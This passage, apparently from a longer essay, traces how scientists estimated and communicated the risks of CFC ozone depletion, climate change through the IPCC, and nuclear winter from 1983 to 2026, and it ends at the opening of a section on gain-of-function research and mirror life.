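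Molina and Rowland calculated that the two main CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, so any damage would keep getting worse for some time after it was detected, even if people stopped releasing the gases. They admitted that they had considered only reactions between gases, because almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaves on the surfaces of particles, a gap that became important eleven years later.

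### Four estimates in eight years

Between 1976 and 1984, the US National Academy of Sciences published four reports estimating how much ozone the world would eventually lose if people kept releasing CFCs at roughly the same rate. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout* gives the 1976 figures, the European Commission gives the 1979 figures, and a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) gives the last two sets.

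| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% (range 2 to 20%) |
| 1979 | 16.5% (range 5 to 28%) |
| 1982 | 5 to 9% |
| 1984 | 2 to 4% |

Other summaries give slightly different figures. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, puts the 1976 estimate at 7.5%. The 1985 international assessment, in a passage reproduced by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), cites the 1984 report for low values of 3 to 5%.

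The swings in predicted ozone loss came mostly from new laboratory measurements. The models contained more than a hundred reactions, each with a measured rate that might be wrong. In the stratosphere, for example, methane reacts with chlorine atoms to form hydrogen chloride, which holds the chlorine until hydroxyl, a fragment of a water molecule, frees it. Around 1980 chemists found that several reactions use up hydroxyl faster than they had thought. With less hydroxyl in the models, more chlorine stayed in hydrogen chloride and the predicted loss fell.

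British scientists distrusted the whole method. The American models treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds or seasons. A similar model at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, gave an ozone loss of 13%, but the result could range from 6% to 22% depending on how fast the modellers assumed air mixes vertically. British and American calculations agreed fairly well when they started from the same assumptions, the European Commission noted, but the two sides disagreed about how far to trust the calculations. Measurements could not settle the matter, because ozone over the northern hemisphere had risen since 1963 for reasons nobody knew.

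In an appendix to the 1982 report, Cicerone expected the estimates to keep oscillating. But he judged that field measurements had supported every element of the original hypothesis, and that there was no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone about 40 kilometres up. He could not say with much confidence how the total amount of ozone would change, because extra ozone might form lower down and offset some of the loss.

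Critics emphasized the swings in these predictions. *The Hole Story* (1992), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, said that predictions had "fluctuated wildly" and that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might increase. Both points were fair about the totals. The revisions corrected the estimated size of the harm, for good reasons, and did not change the mechanism. But they turned out to lead the experts away from the truth, because all of these models lacked the reactions on particles that Molina and Rowland had set aside.

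### Acting before the numbers settled

In 1976 the Academy's committee thought that the government would almost certainly have to restrict CFCs eventually, but could wait up to two years for better data. Physics Today's *Academy delays decision on fluorocarbon regulation* (1976) reports that the committee would then support restrictions if an ultimate ozone loss of more than a few percent still looked like a major possibility. The committee calculated that halving CFC releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of one percent. The delay might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.

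The British and American governments drew opposite conclusions from this advice. The British environment minister Denis Howell told Parliament that November that the Academy wanted more research before anyone decided whether to regulate, which was also his department's position (Hansard, 1976). American agencies began announcing restrictions within a month of the report. They had a decent answer to the charge that they were ignoring it. In its *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, the Environmental Protection Agency explained that it could issue final rules within two years only if it started at once.

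Spray cans were also an easy place to begin. Deodorants, hair sprays and similar products accounted for over half of the world's CFC releases, while home refrigerators accounted for less than 1%. Manufacturers already had other propellants, though some were flammable. American consumers had started to switch before any federal rule, and worldwide releases fell by about 15% between 1974 and 1975, entirely because of the United States. The American ban on CFC aerosols followed in October 1978, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Most other governments waited, and CFCs remained in use in refrigeration, foams and solvents.

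### What came before the Montreal Protocol, and what came after

In March 1985, without an ozone hole in mind, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and exchange information but not to limit CFCs. That May, Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that about 40% of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every southern spring. Japan's Syowa station had recorded an unusually low reading in October 1982, but nobody grasped its significance at the time, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). In the same year that the Academy lowered its forecast to a few percent, British observers were measuring a loss ten times as large over Antarctica.

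Scientists from several countries then completed an international assessment in 1985, sponsored by WMO, the United Nations Environment Programme and American and European agencies, and published it in three volumes in 1986. Until then, each government could prefer its own experts' report. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives the assessment much of the credit for ending that, because negotiators on all sides now started from the same figures.

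Those figures did not include a proven worldwide decline. In 1986 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, reported that two groups of statisticians had found no significant change in total ozone up to 1984. One group estimated a fall of 0.7% per decade, give or take 0.82%. Industry was quoting an honest result from the best data available.

Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before some of the strongest evidence for it had appeared. They agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels by 1989, cut it by 20% by 1993 and by a further 30% by 1998–99, according to the NSW Department of Planning's *Chlorofluorocarbons and Halons that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1989). While diplomats were finishing the text, American research aircraft were flying from southern Chile into the Antarctic stratosphere. Their measurements showed that ozone collapsed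 where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was abundant. Clouds form in the cold of the polar winter, and on the surfaces of their particles locked-up chlorine turns into a form that spring sunlight breaks apart. NASA announced the first results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988, a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported a loss of ozone over the northern mid-latitudes.

Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that they had deliberately left the ozone hole out of their case because its cause was unproven. Satellite pictures of a hole the size of a continent probably had some effect on politicians at home. But if the hole had driven the treaty, governments would probably have banned CFCs. They agreed instead to halve consumption over a decade, which fits a danger known from theory and still uncertain in size.

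CFC-free propellants for spray cans existed in the 1970s, but replacements for the CFCs in refrigerators did not. In 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, accepted the idea of international limits and said it could develop substitutes in about five years if there was a market for them. The treaty created that market, and most of the substitutes arrived afterwards.

The negotiators also expected to be wrong about the numbers, so the protocol requires new expert assessments at least every four years. A two-thirds majority of its members can tighten the limits on substances already listed without each country ratifying the treaty again. Members soon used these powers. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. According to the 2022 assessment, ozone over the Antarctic should return to its 1980 level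 around 2066.

### How the climate panel writes a report

WMO and the Environment Programme also sponsor the climate panel, the IPCC, which assesses research published by others and does none of its own. Every six or seven years it produces one volume each on physical science, impacts and ways of reducing emissions, followed by a synthesis. The later International AI Safety Report uses part of this design.

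Member governments first approve an outline of each volume. Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and a committee of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. The authors write a first draft, and any researcher who claims relevant expertise may comment on it. The authors then revise the draft and send it to experts and governments together. They must answer every comment in writing, and separate review editors check that they do. The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who assessed more than 14,000 publications and received 78,007 comments.

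In the last stage, delegates from all the member governments meet the authors for a week or more and go through the summary for policymakers line by line, agreeing on every sentence by consensus. The authors can block a change that contradicts the chapters, which the governments accept as a whole without editing. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates resisted a sentence saying that people were affecting the climate, and the meeting argued over a single adjective before settling on a "discernible human influence". In Berlin in 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared the charts would be used against them in treaty talks, but the charts remained in the underlying report. Governments can thus keep an inconvenient fact out of the pages most people read, but they have not been able to make the authors state a falsehood. In return,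 governments cannot easily disown the summary, because they approved every word of it.

The authors express uncertainty on two scales. For confidence, they judge how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high), and combine the two into one of five levels from very low to very high. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed phrases:

| Phrase | Probability |
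|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scale lets readers follow expert judgment from one report to the next. In 2001 the panel called it "likely" that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007. In 2013 it called it "extremely likely" that human influence was the dominant cause, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Readers do not always understand these words as the panel intends. In a 2009 study, David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the 2007 report and found that most understood "very likely" as a probability well below 90%.

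### Ice sheets and the cost of agreement

A "likely" range leaves up to a one-in-three chance that the actual value falls outside it. For sea level, the outcomes outside that range include rises that would submerge cities, and critics have long complained that a panel working by consensus gives these outcomes too little attention.

In its 2007 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range excluded any future rapid changes in the flow of ice. Glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica had recently sped up, but the ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce this, and the panel could not agree on what number to add. It noted the exclusion in the table and added in the text that it could not give an upper bound. Newspapers mostly printed 59 centimetres. A casual reader would conclude that the worst case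 had improved since 2001, when the panel's range for 2100 was 9 to 88 centimetres.

Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and colleagues made the general argument that year in *The Limits of Consensus*, a paper in *Science*. They accepted that the panel had needed agreement in its early years, when governments doubted that the problem existed. Once governments believed in it, they wrote, policymakers needed to know about the extremes as much as the central estimate, and the panel should report disagreements among experts. Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later studied how the ice-sheet authors reached their decision. They found that the exclusion resulted from a real scientific difficulty and the way the panel divided its work among chapters, without anyone having to suppress anything.

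The panel has since changed its practice. In 2013 it included ice flow in its projections of sea-level rise, and added that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could push the rise above the likely range by several tenths of a metre this century. In 2021 it gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 under very high emissions, but said that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. It labelled this higher figure "low confidence" and drew it as a dashed line on a chart in the summary.

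Still, the panel's caution in 2007 had some merit. In 2016 two glaciologists calculated that collapsing ice cliffs in Antarctica alone could add more than a metre by 2100. They lowered the figure in 2021, and later modelling has cast doubt on whether the cliffs would fail so fast. A panel that had adopted the 2016 figure would have had to retract it. If the panel instead reports such an outcome and states that its confidence is low, it can warn people without pretending to know how likely the outcome is. This is close to a full shared account of risk, and the panel could have written it in 2007.

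The panel has also made errors that overstate the danger. Its 2007 volume on impacts included a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, which came from a campaigning group's report and had no scientific basis. The panel withdrew the claim in January 2010. An outside review by the world's science academies that year led to tighter rules on sources, conflicts of interest and correcting mistakes.

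### Counting the climate consensus

The panel can report what its authors agree on, but a sceptic may object that governments picked the authors. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure agreement among scientists more broadly.

Oreskes published the first well-known count in *Science* in 2004. She read the abstracts of 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003 that a database listed under "global climate change". Three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that people were warming the planet. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none rejected the claim. The British social scientist Benny Peiser said he had found 34 that rejected or doubted it, but later withdrew that claim for nearly all of them.

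John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2013. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from the years 1991 to 2011. They found 3,896 that endorsed human-caused warming, 78 that rejected it and 40 that were uncertain. The other 7,930, about two-thirds, took no position. The famous figure leaves those out:

3,896 ÷ (3,896 + 78 + 40) ≈ 97%

Cook's team also asked researchers to rate their own papers. Many more papers took a position when judged in full, and again about 97% of those endorsed the claim.

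The economist Richard Tol argued that the study's volunteers, who were recruited through a website that rebuts climate scepticism, had rated abstracts inconsistently. His own reworking still left agreement at about 90%, and Cook's team disputed his corrections. David Legates and colleagues objected that only 41 abstracts by their count, or 0.3% of the total, explicitly stated that people had caused *most* of the recent warming. That figure is misleading too, since few scientists restate the basics of their field in an abstract, and Legates counted every silent paper against the consensus. But he was right to distinguish between causing some warming and causing most of it. Most of the 97% endorsed the mechanism, and many said nothing about the size of its effect. The ratings also didn't measure support for policies such as a carbon tax.

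Later counts have come out higher. Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry examined a random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012 and found that four were sceptical. Krista Myers and colleagues surveyed 2,780 earth scientists and reported in 2021 that 91% attributed warming mostly to human activity, rising to almost 99% among those with the most expertise in climate. Surveys of people and readings of papers have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than either alone. Experimenters have also tested whether hearing the 97% figure changes people's minds.

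### A plan for uncertainty

Public debate looked much more evenly divided than these counts, partly because some people had worked to make it look that way. In April 1998, four months after governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the *New York Times* obtained a plan drafted by a group that met at the American Petroleum Institute. The group included employees of Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern, as well as members of conservative policy groups.

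The planners wrote that they would have won when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and this had become "conventional wisdom". They proposed to recruit scientists new to the debate, train them to speak to journalists and supply material to schools, on a budget of several million dollars. The Institute said the document was only a proposal. It is useful as evidence of the group's stated aim, which was to spread a particular belief about the state of the science regardless of new findings.

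In 2017 Geoffrey Supran and Oreskes compared 187 ExxonMobil documents written between 1977 and 2014 to test whether the company had spoken differently in private and in public. Of those that took a position, about four-fifths of the company's scientific papers and internal documents accepted that people were warming the climate. Only 12% of its paid newspaper articles did, and 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil rejected the analysis and accused them of choosing documents selectively. The study did not measure how many readers the paid articles persuaded, and many Americans had their own political reasons to dislike the remedy.

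### The American government and the panel, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had chosen its five authors (John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer), all known critics of mainstream climate science. They wrote it in about two months. On the day it was published, the Environmental Protection Agency cited the report in proposing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars.

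The five agreed that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that models exaggerate the warming, that it does less economic damage than people believe, and that drastic cuts in emissions might do more harm than good.

More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied in September with a review of over 400 pages, longer than the report. They went through it chapter by chapter and documented selective quotation, outdated evidence and misread studies. Zeke Hausfather, for example, complained that the report used a chart from his work to suggest that climate models overestimate warming, when his paper had found that past models predicted warming well. Some mainstream researchers agreed with some of the report's complaints, such as its objection to treating the highest emissions scenario as business as usual, but these points are not enough to support its main conclusions.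 Later that month a committee of the National Academies found that the evidence for the 2009 finding had grown stronger, and called the harm "beyond scientific dispute".

The five people Wright chose had defended such views openly for years, and there is no good reason to doubt that they believed them. But a minister who wants to know what scientists think does not appoint five people from one side, and in this respect Wright's choice resembles the plan of 1998. He dissolved the group in September after environmental organisations sued, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. The Environmental Protection Agency still repealed the finding in February. It based the decision mainly on its reading of the Clean Air Act, so the repeal did not need the attack on the science.

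The IPCC lost its most powerful member at about the same time. American officials had stayed away from its February 2025 meeting in Hangzhou, and on 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the panel and 65 other international bodies. This weakened support for the panel, but only within one government. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, ruling on countries' obligations to one another over climate change, had treated the panel's reports as the best available science. American researchers are still writing chapters for the next assessment, and a group of universities has taken over nominating them. The remaining governments disagree about the schedule. In Lima in October 2025 they again failed to agree whether the volumes should be ready in time for the 2028 review of the Paris climate agreement.

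## Nuclear winter, 1983 to 2026

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool the land and ruin harvests, even in countries far from the fighting. Chemists tested their theory of ozone loss by flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere, but the decisive test of nuclear winter would be a nuclear war. The theory became famous in the autumn of 1983. Within three years a newspaper had declared it dead, although the scientists who had revised it still thought a nuclear war could cause famine.

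### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion ignites flammable material for kilometres around. The blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings, though it can also blow flames out. With enough fuel and the right weather, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single blaze that draws in air from every side and drives a column of smoke upwards. A firestorm formed in Hiroshima in 1945 but not in Nagasaki.

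Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up over most inhabited places, has almost no rain, so smoke there can stay for years. Soot, the black part of smoke, absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so it can keep rising after the fire is out. The surface below gets less sunlight and cools, with land cooling much faster than the sea, and rainfall decreases.

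To calculate the cooling, researchers have to estimate how much burnable material a target holds (the fuel load), how much soot that material gives off when it burns, how high the smoke rises and how long it stays there. Errors in these estimates compound. In 1984 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, estimated that a major war would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a plausible range of 20 to 650 million.

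A rough calculation shows how much this range matters. Suppose that each gram of smoke blocks 5 square metres of light and that the smoke spreads evenly over the northern hemisphere, which covers about 255 trillion square metres. For 180 million tonnes, or 180 trillion grams, the "optical depth" of the smoke is:

180 trillion g × 5 m² per g ÷ 255 trillion m² ≈ 3.5

At the middle estimate, e^(−3.5), or about 3%, of direct sunlight gets through, which is near-darkness. At the low estimate of 20 million tonnes, the optical depth is about 0.4 and 68% gets through, something like a hazy day.

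### The TTAPS study

The few authoritative studies before the 1980s tended to play down the climatic effects of nuclear war, according to Scientific American's *The Climatic Effects of Nuclear War*. They mostly considered dust and damage to the ozone layer. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to smoke. According to Superinteressante's *O que é inverno nuclear?*, they calculated that smoke from a war that burned a million square kilometres of forest could block between half and 99% of the noon sunlight over the northern hemisphere.

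Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan then added burning cities and calculated temperatures. Their paper, *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* on 23 December 1983, and people soon called it TTAPS after the authors' initials. They adapted a model built to study volcanic eruptions. It was one-dimensional, treating the atmosphere as a single column of air with no winds, seasons or oceans.

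"Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions" (1983) modelled the effects of a range of nuclear wars. In its main scenario, a war of 5,000 megatons put about 225 million tonnes of smoke into the air, and land temperatures fell from 13 °C to about −23 °C within weeks. Across many scenarios of several thousand megatons, light fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures reached −15 to −25 °C. The paper described its results as necessarily imprecise and warned that heat from the oceans would reduce the cooling by perhaps 30% in the middle of continents and 70% on the coasts.

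One scenario that attracted particular attention was a war of only 100 megatons, fought with a thousand fairly small warheads aimed at city centres. It cooled the land almost as much as the 5,000-megaton war did. City centres hold so much fuel that the small war still made about 150 million tonnes of smoke, and once the sky is nearly black, extra smoke makes little difference. The paper concluded that the threshold for a climatic disaster might be very low.

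### Publicity before publication

The television series *Cosmos* had made Sagan, an astronomer, one of the best-known scientists in the United States. He described the findings on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers, almost eight weeks before *Science* printed the paper. A public conference in Washington opened the next day. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes one of the conference's promoters, who thought that the American invasion of Grenada that week had helped. The military restricted coverage, so reporters came home needing another story.

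Sagan (1983) drew conclusions for policy in *Foreign Affairs* while the paper was still in press. He put the threshold for catastrophe very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads and argued that the world should cut its arsenals below that threshold, to a small percentage of their size at the time.

The threshold was the weakest part of the warning. A thousand warheads used on missile silos in empty country would make far less smoke than a thousand used on cities, and the season, the weather and the amount of fuel matter too, so no single number of warheads marks the point at which a war becomes catastrophic. Campaigners found the number useful because it gave them a target for disarmament, although the calculation behind it was uncertain. The atomic scientists of 1946 had combined physics and policy in much the same way.

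Some scientists were angry. Edward Teller, who had debated fallout with Linus Pauling, complained in *Nature* in 1984 that people were using speculative theories to promote a political programme. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember. The climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in 1986 that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". A critic quotes Rathjens and Emanuel in a blog, *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), and also objects that Sagan raised the possibility of human extinction. Sagan did so in a companion paper in *Science*, co-written with biologists, which said that extinction could not be excluded.

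Sagan had a reasonable defence for going public before *Science* published the work. About a hundred scientists had reviewed it at a private meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, and it passed review at *Science*. If he was right, the matter concerned everyone alive, and few people read *Science*. Waiting until December would have changed little about what the public heard. The complaint about emphasis is stronger, because readers of the magazine could hardly have known that the frozen summers came from a model with no oceans, or that the estimate of smoke might be several times too high or too low.

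### How "autumn" came to mean refutation

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, ran a three-dimensional model with winds, seasons and oceans. Thompson and Schneider (1986) summarised the new results in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. In the model, a large war in July cooled land in the northern middle latitudes by roughly 10 to 15 °C on average, against about 35 °C in the main TTAPS scenario. A winter war cooled it by only a few degrees. Winds carried warmth from the oceans over the continents, and rain removed much of the smoke. They wrote that the apocalyptic conclusions of the original theory now had a "vanishingly low level of probability", and that the cooling looked more like autumn than winter.

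Autumn temperatures in July would still be disastrous for farming. The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body, had published a study in 1985 by about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. The scientists found that crops are far more sensitive to cold than people are. A few nights below about 15 °C at the wrong moment can leave rice without grain, and a drop of 3 to 5 °C over the growing season could wipe out wheat in Canada. They also considered the loss of imported food, fuel and fertiliser, and concluded that famine might kill more people than the explosions, including many in countries that had taken no part in the war. Thompson and Schneider did not dispute this conclusion.

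Critics nevertheless treated the reappraisal as the end of the theory. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* that November, Russell Seitz (1986) declared that the theory had been "laid to rest", alongside the energy crisis and the population bomb. He opened with Sagan's own remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than others. This was a fair criticism of the 100-megaton scenario, but Seitz dismissed the whole theory, when the new models had shown only that its most extreme version was unlikely.

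Even the reduced cooling was less certain than the word "autumn" suggested. In the same month, *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for `nuclear winter' studies* (1986) reported in *Nature* that published estimates of smoke varied so much that one could predict either minor or massive effects on climate. Better modelling of winds could not narrow that range. A group at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had also found that sunlight would lift the smoke above the rain, where it would last longer, which tended to worsen the outcome.

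Politics had entered the research too. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency paid for *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986* (Goure, 1986), which reported on how Moscow was using the subject. Nuclear winter was obviously useful to Soviet propagandists, but that has no bearing on physical questions such as how high smoke rises.

A United Nations expert group agreed in 1988 that a major nuclear war carried a high risk of disrupting the global environment, but by then few newspapers were interested. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes a fierce debate among scientists and policymakers that lasted for the rest of the 1980s. The end of the Cold War also made a large nuclear war seem much less likely, which was a sensible reason to worry less about its effects.

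### The oil fires of 1991

In January 1991, as the Gulf War began, Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might send up enough smoke to disrupt the monsoon and harm farming across South Asia. He compared the possible effects to those of Tambora's 1815 eruption, which led to a year without a summer in parts of Europe and North America. In a television debate, the physicist Fred Singer replied that the smoke would stay low and rain would wash it out within days.

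Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and firefighters put out the last one in November. The sky over the Gulf was sometimes black at noon, and the ground beneath the smoke cooled by several degrees. But research aircraft found nearly all the smoke below about 6 kilometres, and the monsoon came as usual. Sagan later listed the prediction among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

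Sagan's failed prediction about the Kuwait oil fires counted against his judgment of how smoke behaves, but it was weak evidence against nuclear winter. The wells burned as separate fires scattered across a desert and could not merge into one hot column, as fires in a burning city might. The Kuwait fires showed that large amounts of black smoke do not always rise into the stratosphere, but not whether smoke from a firestorm would. Few viewers would have separated the two questions, since the same scientist had made both predictions.

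### Smaller wars and the height of the smoke

Alan Robock of Rutgers University, with Toon, Turco and others, reopened the subject in 2007. They modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each used 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities, assuming it would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Their model included the stratosphere in more detail than those of the 1980s. In the simulation, the soot rose well into the stratosphere and stayed for years, and the world cooled by about 1.25 °C on average. In a companion study, 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia cooled the world by 7 to 8 °C and brought summer temperatures below freezing in much of the continental interior.

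The single-digit cooling in Robock's work is a global average that includes the oceans, which barely cool at first, whereas the −25 °C of 1983 was for land. The critic's blog compares the two figures as if the predicted cooling had shrunk again. In the large-war study, parts of Eurasia cooled by more than 30 °C. A 2019 study by Joshua Coupe and colleagues, which Schiff, in *Nuclear Winter Update*, calls a replay of TTAPS with modern models, also found freezing summers. On this evidence the word "winter" is fair, provided that the soot reaches the stratosphere.

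In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues combined climate, crop and trade models to estimate how many people could starve after a nuclear war. They estimated more than 2 billion for a war between India and Pakistan much larger than the one modelled in 2007, and more than 5 billion for a war between the United States and Russia.

All of these studies start with soot already high in the atmosphere and calculate what it would do, without simulating the fires that are supposed to send it up. Two climate models can therefore produce closely matching results that are both wrong if they start from the same mistaken amount of soot.

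In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fire itself, using a suburban part of Atlanta as the target. Most of the simulated soot stayed below the stratosphere, and in their model a war with 100 small bombs had little effect on the world's climate. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that an American suburb has much less to burn than the center of an Indian or Pakistani city, and that the simulation stopped while there was still fuel left. The Los Alamos group responded by simulating denser fuel and reached much the same conclusion.

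Later work suggests that both sides could be right about different cities. In 2020 a team at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory found that smoke from heavy fuel loads reached the stratosphere and cooled the climate about as much as Robock's group had said. With lighter fuel loads, most of the smoke stayed low and the effect was brief. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps calculated that a firestorm's smoke needs extra heat from condensing water vapour to reach the stratosphere, which the original Los Alamos fire simulation had left out. Schiff also points to satellite observations of smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017, which climbed through the stratosphere as soot absorbed sunlight. This supports one step in the nuclear winter theory, but smoke from burning cities may behave differently.

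Several of the scientists who predict severe cooling have campaigned for disarmament, and Los Alamos and Livermore design nuclear weapons. Both sides therefore have a stake in the answer, which is a good reason to want a third party to examine the work.

### The National Academies in 2025

Congress asked for such an examination in a 2021 defence law. The National Academies published the result, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, in June 2025. The committee had access to classified information about the smoke from nuclear fires, but did no modelling of its own and did not say how much any particular war would cool the Earth. Fallout was outside its remit.

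The committee instead set out four war scenarios for future researchers to model, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It criticised many earlier studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has, and some for assuming that countries would fire all their warheads. Past Academies studies and military strategy suggest that they would be more likely to fire about half. The committee found the uncertainty especially large for fires and their emissions, and for human behaviour. Researchers know less about what would burn in a city than in a forest, and they do not know how flattened buildings burn compared with standing ones. Another major unknown is how much soot rain would remove. The committee recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate modellers have done for decades.

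Arms Control Today headlined its account of the report *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate? Scientists Are Divided*. They are divided mainly about the size of the effect. The committee accepted that soot in the stratosphere can last for years, cool the land and reduce harvests. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members at the launch recommended focusing less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That is good advice for modellers who have run the same worst cases many times, but it would be bad advice for a government that wants to know how badly a war could go, for the same reason that the climate panel was wrong to leave rapid ice loss out of its headline range.

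### The United Nations panel

The United Nations had not studied the effects of nuclear war since 1988. In November 2024, 144 states, including China and eight NATO members, voted to set up a new panel, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it, according to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December. The panel's mandate, as set out in *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), covers climate, radiation, health, farming and the world economy in the days, weeks and decades after a war.

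The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts, who first met in September 2025 and chose the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as chair. In *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto* (Cetto, 2025), she told governments that three working groups would cover the physical effects, the direct harm to people and ecosystems, and the knock-on effects for economies and societies. The panel can commission studies as well as review them. It must also identify where scientists agree and where they need more research, so it could produce something close to a shared account of the risk.

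Accounts of the panel's purpose differ. The United Nations disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel*, said in April that the panel had twenty members and did not aim to be alarmist. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor on the panel who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, had told reporters that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. His experience gives him every right to campaign, but the panel has not yet assessed whether nuclear war would cause human extinction, the claim that did TTAPS the most damage.

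UNODA scheduled a session of the panel in Geneva for 14 September 2026. On 3 November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, still described the panel's assessment as under way. The panel's report is due to go to the General Assembly in 2027.

### What faded, and why

The estimated cooling fell between 1983 and 1986 because Thompson and Schneider corrected it with a better model, and the 100-megaton threshold deserved to be dropped. Thompson and Schneider could not have known it, but in later models the soot stays in the atmosphere for years, so they now seem to have overcorrected, as the ozone modellers had by 1984.

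The warning about food faded even though nobody had refuted SCOPE's findings when the *Wall Street Journal* declared nuclear winter dead. Most later work has supported the idea that modest cooling can severely damage crops. But the public had learned that nuclear winter meant frozen darkness and perhaps extinction, so when the darkness became doubtful, people doubted the famine too.

Sagan's publicity probably helped the subject survive. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to him to act, though he had many other reasons to want fewer weapons and was recalling events more than a decade old. The idea also has a name that people still recognise. In October 2026, a commission for *The Lancet* counted nuclear famine among the consequences of nuclear war when it ranked threats to health (reported in Benton, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use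 of AI could end humanity by 2100*).

But it hurt the theory's reputation among scientists, and it tied the public warning to its least reliable number, the 100-megaton result, which newspapers still repeat. El Cronista's *Hay 72 minutos entre la explosión de 100 megatones y el comienzo* presents it as one of the most important findings of 1983. If Sagan had led with failed harvests and given the range of smoke estimates, his article would have been less dramatic, and his critics would have had much less to refute. Toon, his co-author, now begins with the uncertainty. The notice for his October 2026 lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), opens with estimates of deaths in a nuclear war that range from none to everyone on Earth.

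## Gain-of-function research and mirror life, 2011 to 2026

From 2011 virologists argued about whether anyone should make dangerous flu viruses spread more easily. The experiments themselves were the disputed danger, and the people who knew most about them were the ones doing them, whereas nobody who studied nuclear winter wanted to run the decisive experiment. The virologists never agreed, and politicians eventually decided for them. In 2024 another group of biologists warned against creating mirror life, which nobody had yet made, and met much less resistance.

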